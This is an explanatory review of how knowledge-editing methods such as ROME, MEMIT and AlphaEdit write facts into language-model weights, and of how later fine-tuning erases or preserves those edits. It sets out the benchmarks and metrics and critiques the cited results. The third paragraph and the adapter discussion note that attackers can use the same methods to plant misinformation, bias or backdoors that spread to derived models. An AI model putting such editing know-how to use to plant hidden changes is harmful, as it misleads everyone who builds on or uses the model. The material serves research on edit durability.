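# How later fine-tuning erodes factual edits made to a language model's weights

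## What is a factual edit, and what does later fine-tuning change?

Knowledge editing changes a language model's answer about one fact by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. The aim is to leave the model's other answers unchanged and to use far less computation than training the model again. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, usually to fit it to a task or subject area. Both come after pretraining, the long first training on general text, and the same model often goes through one and then the other.

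Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, give an example of an edit followed by fine-tuning. Before the edit, the model completes "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". The edit changes the completion to "Apple". The model is then fine-tuned on data that don't include the edit's subject, relation or object. The answer may still change, because fine-tuning can alter the weights that carry the edit and the weights around them. Researchers often test editing with false statements like this one because a model is unlikely to have learned them in pretraining, so researchers can attribute an answer of "Apple" to the edit.

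An edit that survives fine-tuning can be useful or harmful. A company that has corrected an outdated fact in its base model wants the correction to carry over into every version it fine-tunes from that base, because otherwise it has to edit each version again. But an attacker can use the same methods to plant a bias, misinformation or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and then publish the model for others to build on. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the edit survives, the models they fine-tune from it would inherit the attacker's change and spread it.

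### Facts as triples, layers as memories

Editing researchers represent facts as fact triples, each with a subject s, a relation r and an object o, for example (Windows Mobile 6.5, developed by, Microsoft). The subject and relation form a prompt, and the object is the expected completion. An edit replaces the original object, here Microsoft, with a target object o*, here Apple.

Triples run in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate treatment, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They also note that triples do not cover mathematical, procedural or linguistic knowledge, or reasoning about space and time.

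To see where an edit goes, one needs a rough picture of the transformer, the network design behind these models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters on which much of this research relies, has 48 of them. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to every hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each token separately, using two matrices. Its input matrix turns the hidden state into a longer vector, a non-linear function acts on that vector, and the output matrix W turns the result back into a vector of the original length. The vector that enters the output matrix is the key, k. The vector that comes out is the value,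 v, so that

v = Wk.

The terms "key" and "value" in this setting come largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They took a 16-layer model, picked ten MLP neurons at random from each layer, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as text that ends in a range of times, or text about television shows. In the upper layers, a neuron's output weights also tended to favour the word that came next in such text. The word they ranked highest matched the next word in only about 3.5% of cases, but the rate expected by chance is 0.0004%.

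Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as a separate memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), instead treats the whole output matrix as the memory and the pattern of activity across all the neurons as the key. This is a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The keys form the columns of a matrix K, and the matching values form the columns of V. A matrix W stores the pairs if WK ≈ V, and the best W minimises the summed squared error ‖WK − V‖². When there are more pairs than the matrix can hold exactly, each retrieved value is slightly off.

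ROME treats the output matrix of a pretrained model as if it were already the best W for some large, unknown collection of keys and values. The editing formulas below follow from this modelling assumption.

### How ROME writes one fact

ROME is a locate-then-edit method, which picks a layer that appears to store the fact and computes a weight change there. The evidence for which layer to edit comes from causal tracing, which runs the model repeatedly on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenters first record every hidden state in a clean run. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which greatly lowers the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle". They then repeat the corrupted run but restore one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and measure how far that probability recovers.

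Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token gave a peak gain of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore chose to edit an MLP at the subject's last token.

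The MLP figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring the output of one MLP alone had a negligible effect. So the tracing is better evidence for a band of middle layers than for any single layer in it. ROME nonetheless edits a single layer. In GPT-2 XL this is layer 18, which is near the centre of the band and is where trial edits carried over best to rephrased prompts. ROME's inventors conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. How much the tracing helps in choosing a layer is uncertain. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that this kind of tracing gives limited insight into the best layer to edit. Wen and Zhang place ROME edits at layer 6 in their main experiments on GPT-2 XL.

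ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, but the model does not always retrieve the fact there. For "Windows Media Player", tracing showed that the model retrieves the manufacturer at the word "Windows" and that the later words hardly matter. The same could well be true of a name like "Windows Mobile 6.5".

With the layer fixed, ROME computes the key k*, the vector that enters the output matrix when the model reads the subject's last token. Earlier text affects this vector, so ROME averages it over several contexts:

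k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N short random texts generated by the model, xⱼ + s is that text followed by the subject, and k(·) returns the vector at the subject's last token. The main text of the ROME paper gives fifty prefixes of two to ten tokens, but the implementation appendix gives twenty, ten of five tokens and ten of ten tokens.

The key does not depend on the relation, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and in the Windows Mobile prompt the words "was developed by" come after the subject. A question about the system's release date would therefore produce much the same key as a question about its developer, so the value has to encode the new fact without damaging the model's other knowledge of the subject.

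That value, v*, is the vector that would lead the model to the target object if the output matrix returned it for k*. ROME finds v* by gradient descent, in at most twenty steps, with the model's weights frozen. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and adjusts z to lower a loss with two terms. The first is the negative log-probability of the target object o* after the prompt, averaged over the random prefixes. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions with and without z for the prompt "[subject] is a". This term is meant to keep the model treating Windows Mobile as an operating system while the edit changes the name of its maker.

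Only now does ROME touch the weights. It looks for a new output matrix W' that returns exactly v* for k* and otherwise keeps the squared error on the old keys and values as small as possible. The solution is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

W is the output matrix before the edit, and v* − Wk* is the gap between the value ROME is meant to store and the value the old matrix returns. C is KKᵀ, the sum over the old keys of each key multiplied by its own transpose. It records which directions those keys occupy and how heavily. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column vector into a row. The denominator of Λ is a single number, so Λ is the gap vector rescaled. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing because the matrix it adds to W is a column times a row, which always has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row).

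The derivation assumes that W is the least-squares solution for the old pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Minimising the same error subject to W'k* = v*, using a Lagrange multiplier Λ, gives W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W' − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹, which is symmetric, gives the update, and substituting the update into W'k* = v* gives Λ.

Nobody has access to the keys that pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors that the model produces when it processes Wikipedia articles. The sample includes every kind of token, not only the subjects of facts. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

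A small example shows what C⁻¹ does. Suppose that keys have two entries, that k* = (1, 1), and that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the old keys tend to be larger in the first entry than in the second. Then C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9, and the update equals the gap vector times the row (0.1, 0.9). The output for k* moves by the full gap, while the output for (1, 0) moves by a tenth of it and the output for (0, 1) by nine-tenths. Without C, the last two would each move by half the gap. ROME thus pushes the change into directions that ordinary text seldom uses, but the output for any other key k still changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk.

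The KL term does not always protect the subject. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it attributed the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, an error they call essence drift. An edit can also affect text beyond the edited statement in ways that look like understanding. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby.

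### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. When it is applied repeatedly, its performance starts to degrade at around 32 facts, according to tests in the MEMIT paper. MEMIT is a method for writing thousands of facts together. Meng and colleagues used each method to write 10,000 facts from a question-answering benchmark into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The model's top answer was the new object for 96.7% of the facts with MEMIT and 21.0% with repeated ROME.

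MEMIT changes the problem that the update solves. It stacks the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of M₁, and it minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together. With R = M₁ − WK₁ for the gaps, the change to the weights is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀, which takes the place of C, is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ (typically 15,000) that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT differs from ROME in requiring W'k* = v* only approximately rather than exactly, which gives a closed formula for a whole batch of edits.

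For a single fact, let q = (C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. The MEMIT formula moves the output for k* by q/(1 + q) of the distance to its target, while ROME moves it the whole way. With the toy numbers above, q is 10/9, so MEMIT covers just over half the distance. A larger λ makes q smaller and the edit weaker. MEMIT's shortfall may be why ROME carries over better to rephrased prompts when there are few facts. Meng and colleagues point to ROME's hard constraint as the likely cause.

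MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent, much as ROME does, to find the hidden state that layer 8 should output at the subject's last token. It then updates layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and this target. Because changing one layer alters the input to the next, MEMIT runs the model again before updating layer 4, whose update is meant to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. It continues this way up to layer 8, whose update is meant to supply all of what remains. No layer changes very much, and the fact is stored in six matrices rather than the one ROME would use.

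In MEMIT the old associations are one consideration in a trade-off. They can lose, and when edits follow one another in many rounds the damage adds up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the trade-off with a prohibition. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts that the edit should leave alone, which they sample from 100,000 triples drawn from Wikipedia. They construct a projection matrix P such that PK₀ = 0, and they allow only updates of the form ΔP. Then

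(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the edited matrix returns the same values as before for every preserved key, whatever Δ may be. To build P they decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the preserved keys spread, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much they spread that way. They discard every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue and project onto the rest, the null space. In the toy case, if the preserved keys used only the first entry, P would delete the first entry of the update, and the key (1, 0) would give exactly its old output.

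With preserved knowledge out of harm's way, the formula can concentrate on the new facts:

Δ_AlphaEdit = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds, so that a new round disturbs those facts as little as possible. The identity matrix I comes from a term that keeps the update small. In code, this is a one-line addition to MEMIT.

The equation above holds only approximately, because real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01. The guarantee also covers only a sample of keys, not everything the model knows. It limits how much the edit disturbs old knowledge at the moment of editing, and does not protect the edit from later training. By design, an AlphaEdit update lies in directions that the sampled facts hardly use.

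### Editors that learn to edit

Other methods train a network to compute the update. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces one called MEND, which starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would move the weights. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so a small editor network can take those two vectors as input instead of the full matrix. MEND trains these editor networks on a large set of example edits. The training rewards the right answer to rephrased questions and penalises changed predictions on unrelated inputs. Once the editor networks are trained, each new fact needs one gradient and one pass through them.

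MEND adds up the changes it computes for different facts, and these can cancel one another when there are many facts. MALMEN, from Tan and colleagues, keeps the same kind of editor network but combines its outputs by least squares. It finds the single weight change whose effects on the keys best match the changes the network proposed for them. The formula has nearly the same form as MEMIT's, and the method scales to thousands of facts. Neither MEND nor MALMEN identifies where a fact is stored.

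### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Every method so far produces an ordinary model with some altered matrices. Nothing marks the altered entries, so a training program that loads the model treats them like any others.

Full fine-tuning may change all of the model's weights. It starts from the edited weights and repeatedly moves them along the gradient so that the model assigns higher probability to the outputs in the training data. If training changes an edited matrix W' by ΔW, the result is W' + ΔW, a single matrix that doesn't store the edit and the training change separately. Training also changes earlier layers, so the edited layer may receive a somewhat different key for the same subject.

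LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts what can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to chosen matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and c columns, the addition is the product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and c columns, and the rank r is small. An input x then produces

W₀x + BAx,

up to a constant scaling factor on the second term. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of almost 16.8 million. B begins at zero, so training sets out from exactly the model it was given. In an edited model W₀ is the edited matrix W', and the edit sits in the frozen part.

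The user chooses which matrices receive an adapter (the usual name for the pair A and B). In their original study, Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the MLPs unchanged. With that choice, an edited MLP matrix has no adapter of its own, so training can affect the edited fact only through the hidden states that flow into the edited layer or onward from it.

DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a second trainable part. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a direction and a length. As *BoRA* (2024) describes the method, DoRA adds the low-rank product to the frozen matrix, scales every column of the sum to length one, and multiplies each column by a trained number from a vector m:

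W_DoRA = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖,

where the division and the multiplication both go column by column. A LoRA adapter of low rank can change a matrix along only a few directions at once. DoRA can also stretch or shrink every column, including those on which an edit depends.

While a LoRA adapter remains unmerged, with its matrices stored separately and added in at run time, the edited weights stay intact. If the fine-tuned model no longer completes the Windows Mobile prompt with Apple, the adapter has overridden the edit without deleting it, and removing the adapter restores the answer. An adapter needs little capacity to do this. A ROME edit is a column times a row, which is also the form of a rank-one LoRA addition, so a rank-one adapter on the same matrix could cancel the edit completely, although ordinary training does not aim for that.

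Users can also merge an adapter by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the sum. The stored model then no longer contains the edited matrix W₀ separately, but anyone who has kept A and B can recover it by subtracting BA. DoRA also permits merging, according to *ChainDoRA* (2026), but subtraction alone will not undo it because DoRA also changes the lengths of the columns. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate part to remove, so recovering the edited weights requires a copy saved before the training.

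The distinction matters in practice because, as Cheng and colleagues describe, many organisations keep one base model and attach a different adapter for each task or client. An adapter that happens to suppress a malicious edit protects only the product that uses it. The edit stays in the base model and may still be fully effective with the next adapter trained on that model.

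## How is an edit's survival measured?

If researchers edit a model to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and it gives a different answer after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have undone the edit. But the edit may also have failed from the start, or the fine-tuning may push any copy of the model towards some other company, edited or not. To tell these cases apart, researchers need four versions of the model: the original, an edited copy, a copy that is only fine-tuned, and a copy that is edited and then fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues build all four.

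The original model's score is the baseline without any edit. Testing the edited copy before fine-tuning shows which edits worked, so that researchers don't mistake failed edits for lost ones. The fine-tuned-only copy shows the effect of fine-tuning alone. Suppose the original model passes the test for 20% of the target objects and the fine-tuned-only copy passes it for 35%. A score of 35% for the edited and fine-tuned copy would be no evidence that any edit survived, even though it is well above 20%.

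Wen and Zhang use a fine-tuned-only copy to check whether editing makes pretrained facts easier to forget. Cheng and colleagues use theirs mainly to confirm that the model learned the fine-tuning task, and they measure the loss of edits by comparing the two edited copies.

### CounterFact and zsRE

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of test facts. CounterFact, published by Meng and colleagues with ROME, has 21,919 records, each containing a false statement to be edited into the model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Two paraphrase prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", test whether the edit holds for other wordings. Ten neighbourhood prompts cover other subjects that share the original object, such as the Turkish Historical Society, for which the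 answer should still be Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose close neighbours because an edit is most likely to affect other subjects that the model represents similarly.

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older question-answering collection that editing researchers adapted. One of its records asks "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and has the target 1958. It adds a rephrased question and an unrelated one, about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. All the targets in zsRE are true, so an edit may install something the model already knew.

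The two benchmarks also define edit success (ES) differently. Write p for the prompt, o* for the target object and oᶜ for the original object, which in CounterFact is the true answer whether or not the model knew it. An edit passes on CounterFact if

P(o* | p) > P(oᶜ | p),

and on zsRE if o* is the model's most probable answer to p. Suppose that after fine-tuning the model gives Istanbul a probability of 30%, Glasgow 5% and Ankara 2%. The edit passes CounterFact's test because Glasgow still beats Ankara, though anyone who asked the model would hear Istanbul. Under zsRE's rule it fails.

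Paraphrase success (PS) applies the same test to the reworded prompts. On CounterFact, neighbourhood success (NS) reverses the inequality, because the original object should remain more probable for the neighbours. On zsRE, NS is the model's accuracy on the unrelated question. Meng and colleagues found that this measure is insensitive to damage, because a randomly drawn question is rarely close enough to the edited subject for the edit to affect the answer.

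zsRE has another limitation for studies of survival. In loading code for the benchmark that Hugging Face hosts, the field for the original object contains only an end-of-text marker. A researcher who wants to know whether the old answer has come back must therefore record what the model answered before the edit.

### Reading a CounterFact score after training

Even an unedited model scores above zero on ES for CounterFact. It sometimes assigns the false object a higher probability than the true one, perhaps because it hasn't learned the fact or because the false object is a more common word. The ROME paper reports a baseline of 22.2% for GPT-2 XL, and other models differ considerably. The Llama 3 figures below come from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) and agree closely with those Fang and colleagues reported for the same model.

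| Unedited model | CounterFact ES | CounterFact PS | CounterFact NS | zsRE ES | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 22.2% | Meng and colleagues (ROME) |
| GPT-J | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 26.4% | Meng and colleagues (MEMIT) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% | Suresh and Hariharan |

In each row, ES and NS on CounterFact add up to nearly 100%. This is expected because, without an edit, both scores compare the same two objects for subjects whose true object is the original one.

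If ES for an edited GPT-2 XL falls from 100% to about 22% after fine-tuning, the model prefers the original objects as often as it did before editing. This suggests that the edits have reverted but doesn't prove it, because ES compares only the original and edited objects. The model might now answer "Istanbul" while rating Ankara, the original object, just above Glasgow, the edited one. Unedited models are usually assumed to score about 20%. That fits GPT-2 XL, and Cheng and colleagues report exactly 20% for Llama 2 on a set of 100 facts, but for Llama 3 8B a score of about 20% would be well above the baseline.

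A score near 50% suggests that the model has become indifferent between the two objects. Meng and colleagues produced a clear case when they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J. ES came out at 50.2%, PS at 50.4% and NS at 50.2%, as if the model were tossing a coin each time. The text it generated also had almost nothing in common with reference articles on the topic. But an ES of 50% has another possible explanation. If a share f of the edits is intact and the rest have returned to the baseline b, then

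ES = f + (1 − f)b,

and with b = 22.2% an ES of 50% means that about 36% of the edits are intact. NS helps to separate the two cases: general indifference drags it down to 50% as well, while a mixture of intact and reverted edits should leave it near its usual level.

The baseline also distorts percentage losses. A fall from 100% to 22.2% is a relative loss of 77.8%, but on GPT-2 XL it returns the score to its pre-edit level. ES also counts a narrow lead for the target object the same as a wide one, so the target can lose most of its probability before the score falls. The ROME paper therefore also reports the average of P(o*) − P(oᶜ), which is −4.8 percentage points for the unedited GPT-2 XL and 97.9 after ROME edits.

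### Retention rate and edit flip ratio

Wen and Zhang use a retention rate instead of a pairwise comparison. It is the share of tested facts for which the model's top answer is still the expected one. Models often continue a prompt with a stop word like "the", so Wen and Zhang let the model generate until it produces a token that is not a stop word, and compare that token with the first token of the expected answer. (Their formula describes a slightly different rule, which takes the highest-ranked token that is not a stop word.) The measure works for both edited and pretrained facts, so their retention rates can be compared.

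This measure works only if the model initially gave the true answer a clear lead in probability. Wen and Zhang noticed that the probabilities of the top two candidates sometimes differed by less than 0.03, so a tiny disturbance could change the answer. They kept only facts whose true answer led the runner-up by at least 0.1.

Neither ES nor the retention rate follows individual edits through training. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli did so for repeated editing in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), where they tracked the percentage of successful edits that a model forgot as they made further edits. The edit flip ratio (EFR) of Cheng and colleagues applies the idea to fine-tuning:

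EFR = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning).

The denominator follows their written definition, since the formula they print leaves it ambiguous.

Each edit has one of four outcomes. A stable edit works before and after fine-tuning, and an erased edit works only before. An emergent edit works only after fine-tuning, and an impossible edit never works. Suppose an editor attempts 1,000 edits and 900 succeed. After fine-tuning, 200 of those 900 fail and 50 of the 100 failed edits now work. That gives 700 stable, 200 erased, 50 emergent and 50 impossible edits.

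| | Works after training | Fails after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked before | 700 stable | 200 erased | 900 |
| Failed before | 50 emergent | 50 impossible | 100 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

ES falls from 90% to 75%, a drop of 15 percentage points, or a relative loss of 15/90 = 16.7%. EFR is higher, at 200/900 = 22.2%, because the 50 emergent edits offset some of the erased ones in ES but don't affect EFR.

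Emergent edits are surprising because the fine-tuning data is unrelated to them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an edit meant to make French the native language of Symeon of Polotsk. The edited model still answered "Russian" and switched to "French" only after fine-tuning. They suspect that edits written in the same batch can block one another, and that fine-tuning sometimes removes the blocking edit. Their examples of erased edits include both forms of decay. In one, the model returned to its original answer, India. In another, the edit had changed an engraver's city from Paris to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered "London".

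These examples are based on the text the models generated, whereas EFR uses the benchmark's own test, and on CounterFact the two can disagree. If the model generates "London" but still assigns Philadelphia a higher probability than Paris, a reader would call the edit erased, but EFR would not count it as erased.

### Why EFR has a lower bound

Let a, b and c be the numbers of stable, erased and emergent edits. The number of working edits is a + b before training and a + c after it, so

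relative loss of ES = (b − c)/(a + b) = EFR − c/(a + b).

Because c cannot be negative, EFR is always at least as large as the relative loss, and the two are equal only when no edit emerges. When ES falls, the drop in percentage points is at most the relative loss, so EFR is also at least as large as the drop.

Several of Cheng and colleagues' zsRE results break this rule. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits and LoRA fine-tuning, ES drops by 10.28 points while EFR is 5.00%. The derivation assumes that every edit either passes or fails, which is how their appendix defines zsRE success. But with 100 pass-or-fail edits, every score would be a whole percentage, and ES before fine-tuning is 99.07%. The scores probably include partial credit for each correct token.

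Yang, Sun and colleagues describe this kind of scoring as standard in editing research in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). It relies on teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the question and the correct answer together and reads off its prediction at every position of the answer in a single pass (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). For example, one of Cheng and colleagues' impossible edits has the target "12 May 1977", and the model answers "1 May 1977". If the date consists of three tokens and the model predicts the month and year correctly when given the correct tokens before them, the edit scores two-thirds of a point. ES can therefore fall because answers become slightly worse, without a matching number of edits going from right to wrong.

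Partial credit cannot explain every mismatch between the drop in ES and the EFR. On CounterFact, where an edit can only pass or fail, GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits loses 16.87 points of ES under DoRA with an EFR of 0.46%, so the two numbers cannot come from the same set of edits. The corresponding zsRE result, a drop of 66.17 points with an EFR of zero, is hard to believe under any scoring rule.

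Teacher forcing also makes edits look more successful than they are in use, because an early mistake does not affect the rest of the answer. When Yang and colleagues let edited models write freely and had another language model judge the answers, average success on zsRE fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. Two methods that add memory modules to the model did worst. ROME on Llama 3 8B fell from 99.6% to 82.0%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the standard scores may be unreliable, so they focus on changes between scores. This helps if the scores are inflated by about the same amount before and after fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that they are.

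### Keeping the fine-tuning fair

Even a perfect measure of survival would mislead if the training data contained the true answer. A model fine-tuned on text stating that Microsoft developed Windows Mobile learns the old fact again. Wen and Zhang therefore delete every training text that contains a content word from the edited prompt or from the true answer. The content words in the Windows Mobile prompt are "window", "mobile" and "develop". They also filter for the pretrained facts, because a text that repeated one would strengthen it and exaggerate the contrast with edits. The filter still leaves in text about Intel or Nokia, which can make a rival answer more likely without contradicting the edit.

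Cheng and colleagues do not describe such a filter. They fine-tune on commonsense questions and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer. The commonsense questions seem unlikely to mention the obscure people and places in the benchmarks, but HotpotQA is full of named people and places. Some of the edit loss they measure after training on HotpotQA could therefore come from training data that directly contradicts the edits.

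The amount of training also has to be comparable. If one editor's models trained for longer than another's, that alone might explain a difference in survival. Wen and Zhang stop every run on a given task at the same level of performance, for example when the loss on held-out web text falls below 3.1 or when a classifier of film reviews passes 95% accuracy. For instruction tuning of GPT-2 XL, their main text gives a loss threshold of 2.5 but their appendix gives 1.7, which would mean more training. They also continue each edit until its loss is below a threshold, so every edit works before fine-tuning starts, and the retention rate afterwards is 100% minus the share of edits that flipped.

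Training runs stopped at equal performance can still differ in length. When Wen and Zhang froze most of a model's layers, the remaining layers needed more passes through the data to reach the same loss. Cheng and colleagues instead reuse the training settings from the LoRA and DoRA papers, so the settings stay the same but the amount learned can vary from model to model.

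## How quickly does an edited fact fade, and what replaces it?

Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained it on ordinary web text. "Apple" stopped being the model's top answer during the first pass through the data. The new top answer was "Intel", not the original "Microsoft". Their study compares four editing methods and four kinds of later training, and they followed this edit more closely than any other.

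### Four editors and four kinds of training

Wen and Zhang chose 50 CounterFact facts to edit and 100 pretrained facts to leave alone, separately for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B because the two models know different facts. Both models clearly preferred the true answers before editing, so the edits had to displace them. GPT-2 XL gave the true answers to its 50 facts an average probability of 0.407, compared with 0.088 for the runners-up, and for Llama 3 8B the averages were 0.467 and 0.112.

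The simplest of the four editors fine-tunes only one MLP output matrix, in layer 1, on the new fact alone. ROME changes layer 6, and MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8. MALMEN, which uses a trained network to compute its updates, changes the last six layers of GPT-2 XL, 43 to 48. MEMIT wrote ten facts into each copy of the model, so five copies covered all 50 facts. The other three editors wrote one fact into each copy, so each editor required 50 edited models for every training task.

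Each edited GPT-2 XL then went through one of four kinds of training. The updates per pass listed below are calculated from the batch sizes and the dataset sizes before filtering removed some of the texts.

| Training data | Examples | Learning rate | Updates per pass | Training stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web text | 60,000 | 0.00005 | about 234 | loss below 3.1 |
| Other CounterFact facts | 3,000 | 0.00002 | about 12 | accuracy above 70% |
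| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 0.00002 | about 391 | accuracy above 95% |
| Tulu 3 instructions | 10,000 | 0.00002 | about 156 | loss below 2.5 or 1.7 |

The CounterFact task uses facts that the pretrained model got wrong and trains it to give the true answers. These facts have the same short-sentence form as the edits but different content. In the IMDB task, the model learns to label reviews as positive or negative through an extra layer attached to its final hidden state. This task never asks the model to predict the next word, so any edit it destroys is lost without direct competition from new text. The Tulu 3 task pairs instructions with responses. (The main text also describes this dataset as film reviews with sentiment labels, apparently a sentence carried over from the IMDB description.)

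A shared stopping point allows comparisons between editors within one task, but not between tasks. Reaching a loss of 3.1 on web text takes a different amount of learning from reaching 70% accuracy on short facts, and the learning rates differ too. In every task except IMDB, the examples used to decide when to stop came from the training set, so the model could reach the threshold partly by memorising them.

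The IMDB threshold has a different weakness. Wen and Zhang checked accuracy every five updates on only 100 reviews. A model whose real accuracy is 93% has about a one in six chance of scoring above 95% on any one check, so some runs may have stopped early by luck.

### Which edits survived

After training on web text, film reviews or instructions, ROME and MEMIT edits had the lowest retention rates in GPT-2 XL. MALMEN edits survived about as often as pretrained facts, around 80% of which were retained. When the later training used other CounterFact facts instead, ROME had the highest retention rate of all the editors, and MALMEN edits survived less often than pretrained facts.

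Wen and Zhang ran only the instruction task on Llama 3 8B, with 100,000 examples and a stricter stopping loss of 1.0. They did not include MEMIT in that test.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL: web text, reviews or instructions | GPT-2 XL: other CounterFact facts | Llama 3 8B: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning | above ROME and MEMIT | below ROME | 63.4% |
| ROME | among the lowest | highest | 37.4% |
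| MEMIT | below ROME | below ROME | not tested |
| MALMEN | similar to pretrained facts | below ROME and pretrained facts | 81.5% |

All of the ROME edits in Llama 3 8B worked before an ordinary round of instruction tuning, and a little over a third survived it. Pretrained facts in the same models stayed at about 82%.

The Llama percentages don't quite fit the design. If each of 50 edits passes or fails once, the retention rate has to be a multiple of 2%, and none of the three rates is. They may be averages over several checkpoints or repeated runs, but Wen and Zhang describe neither.

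The sample is also small. With 50 independent edits, a rate of 37.4% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The gap of 26 points between ROME and single-layer fine-tuning is then about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to put down to chance. The gap of 18 points between single-layer fine-tuning and MALMEN is about two standard errors, so it is less secure. (Both calculations ignore the fact that the editors worked on the same 50 facts, which would probably make the comparison somewhat sharper.)

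Wen and Zhang attribute MEMIT's poor results to its writing ten facts at once, which changes the model more than writing one. That is plausible, but MEMIT also spreads each edit over six layers and reaches its target values only approximately. Running MEMIT with one fact per model would show whether the number of facts is responsible.

### Does a shared format protect an edit?

Wen and Zhang propose that ROME does so well after CounterFact training because a ROME edit conditions the model to process facts in the form of CounterFact prompts. Later training in the same format would then preserve the edit, while training in a different format would damage it.

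The change in ranking needs some explanation of this sort, because the amount of training can't account for it alone. The CounterFact task has a lower learning rate than the web-text task and only about 12 updates per pass, so it may have changed the model less. That would help ROME edits survive, but it should have helped the other editors too, and both MALMEN and single-layer fine-tuning did poorly on this task in particular.

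The same comparison is a problem for the format explanation. All four editors wrote facts from CounterFact, so if a shared format were enough to protect an edit, MALMEN and single-layer fine-tuning should also have benefited. For the explanation to hold, ROME would have to tie its edits to a format more closely than those two methods do. If anything, its procedure suggests the opposite, because ROME computes its key and value over prompts preceded by random text.

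Wen and Zhang also say, more generally, that training data in a format close to the pretraining data tends to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Their results give this little support, because retention of pretrained facts was around 80% after all four tasks, including film-review classification, which looks nothing like pretraining.

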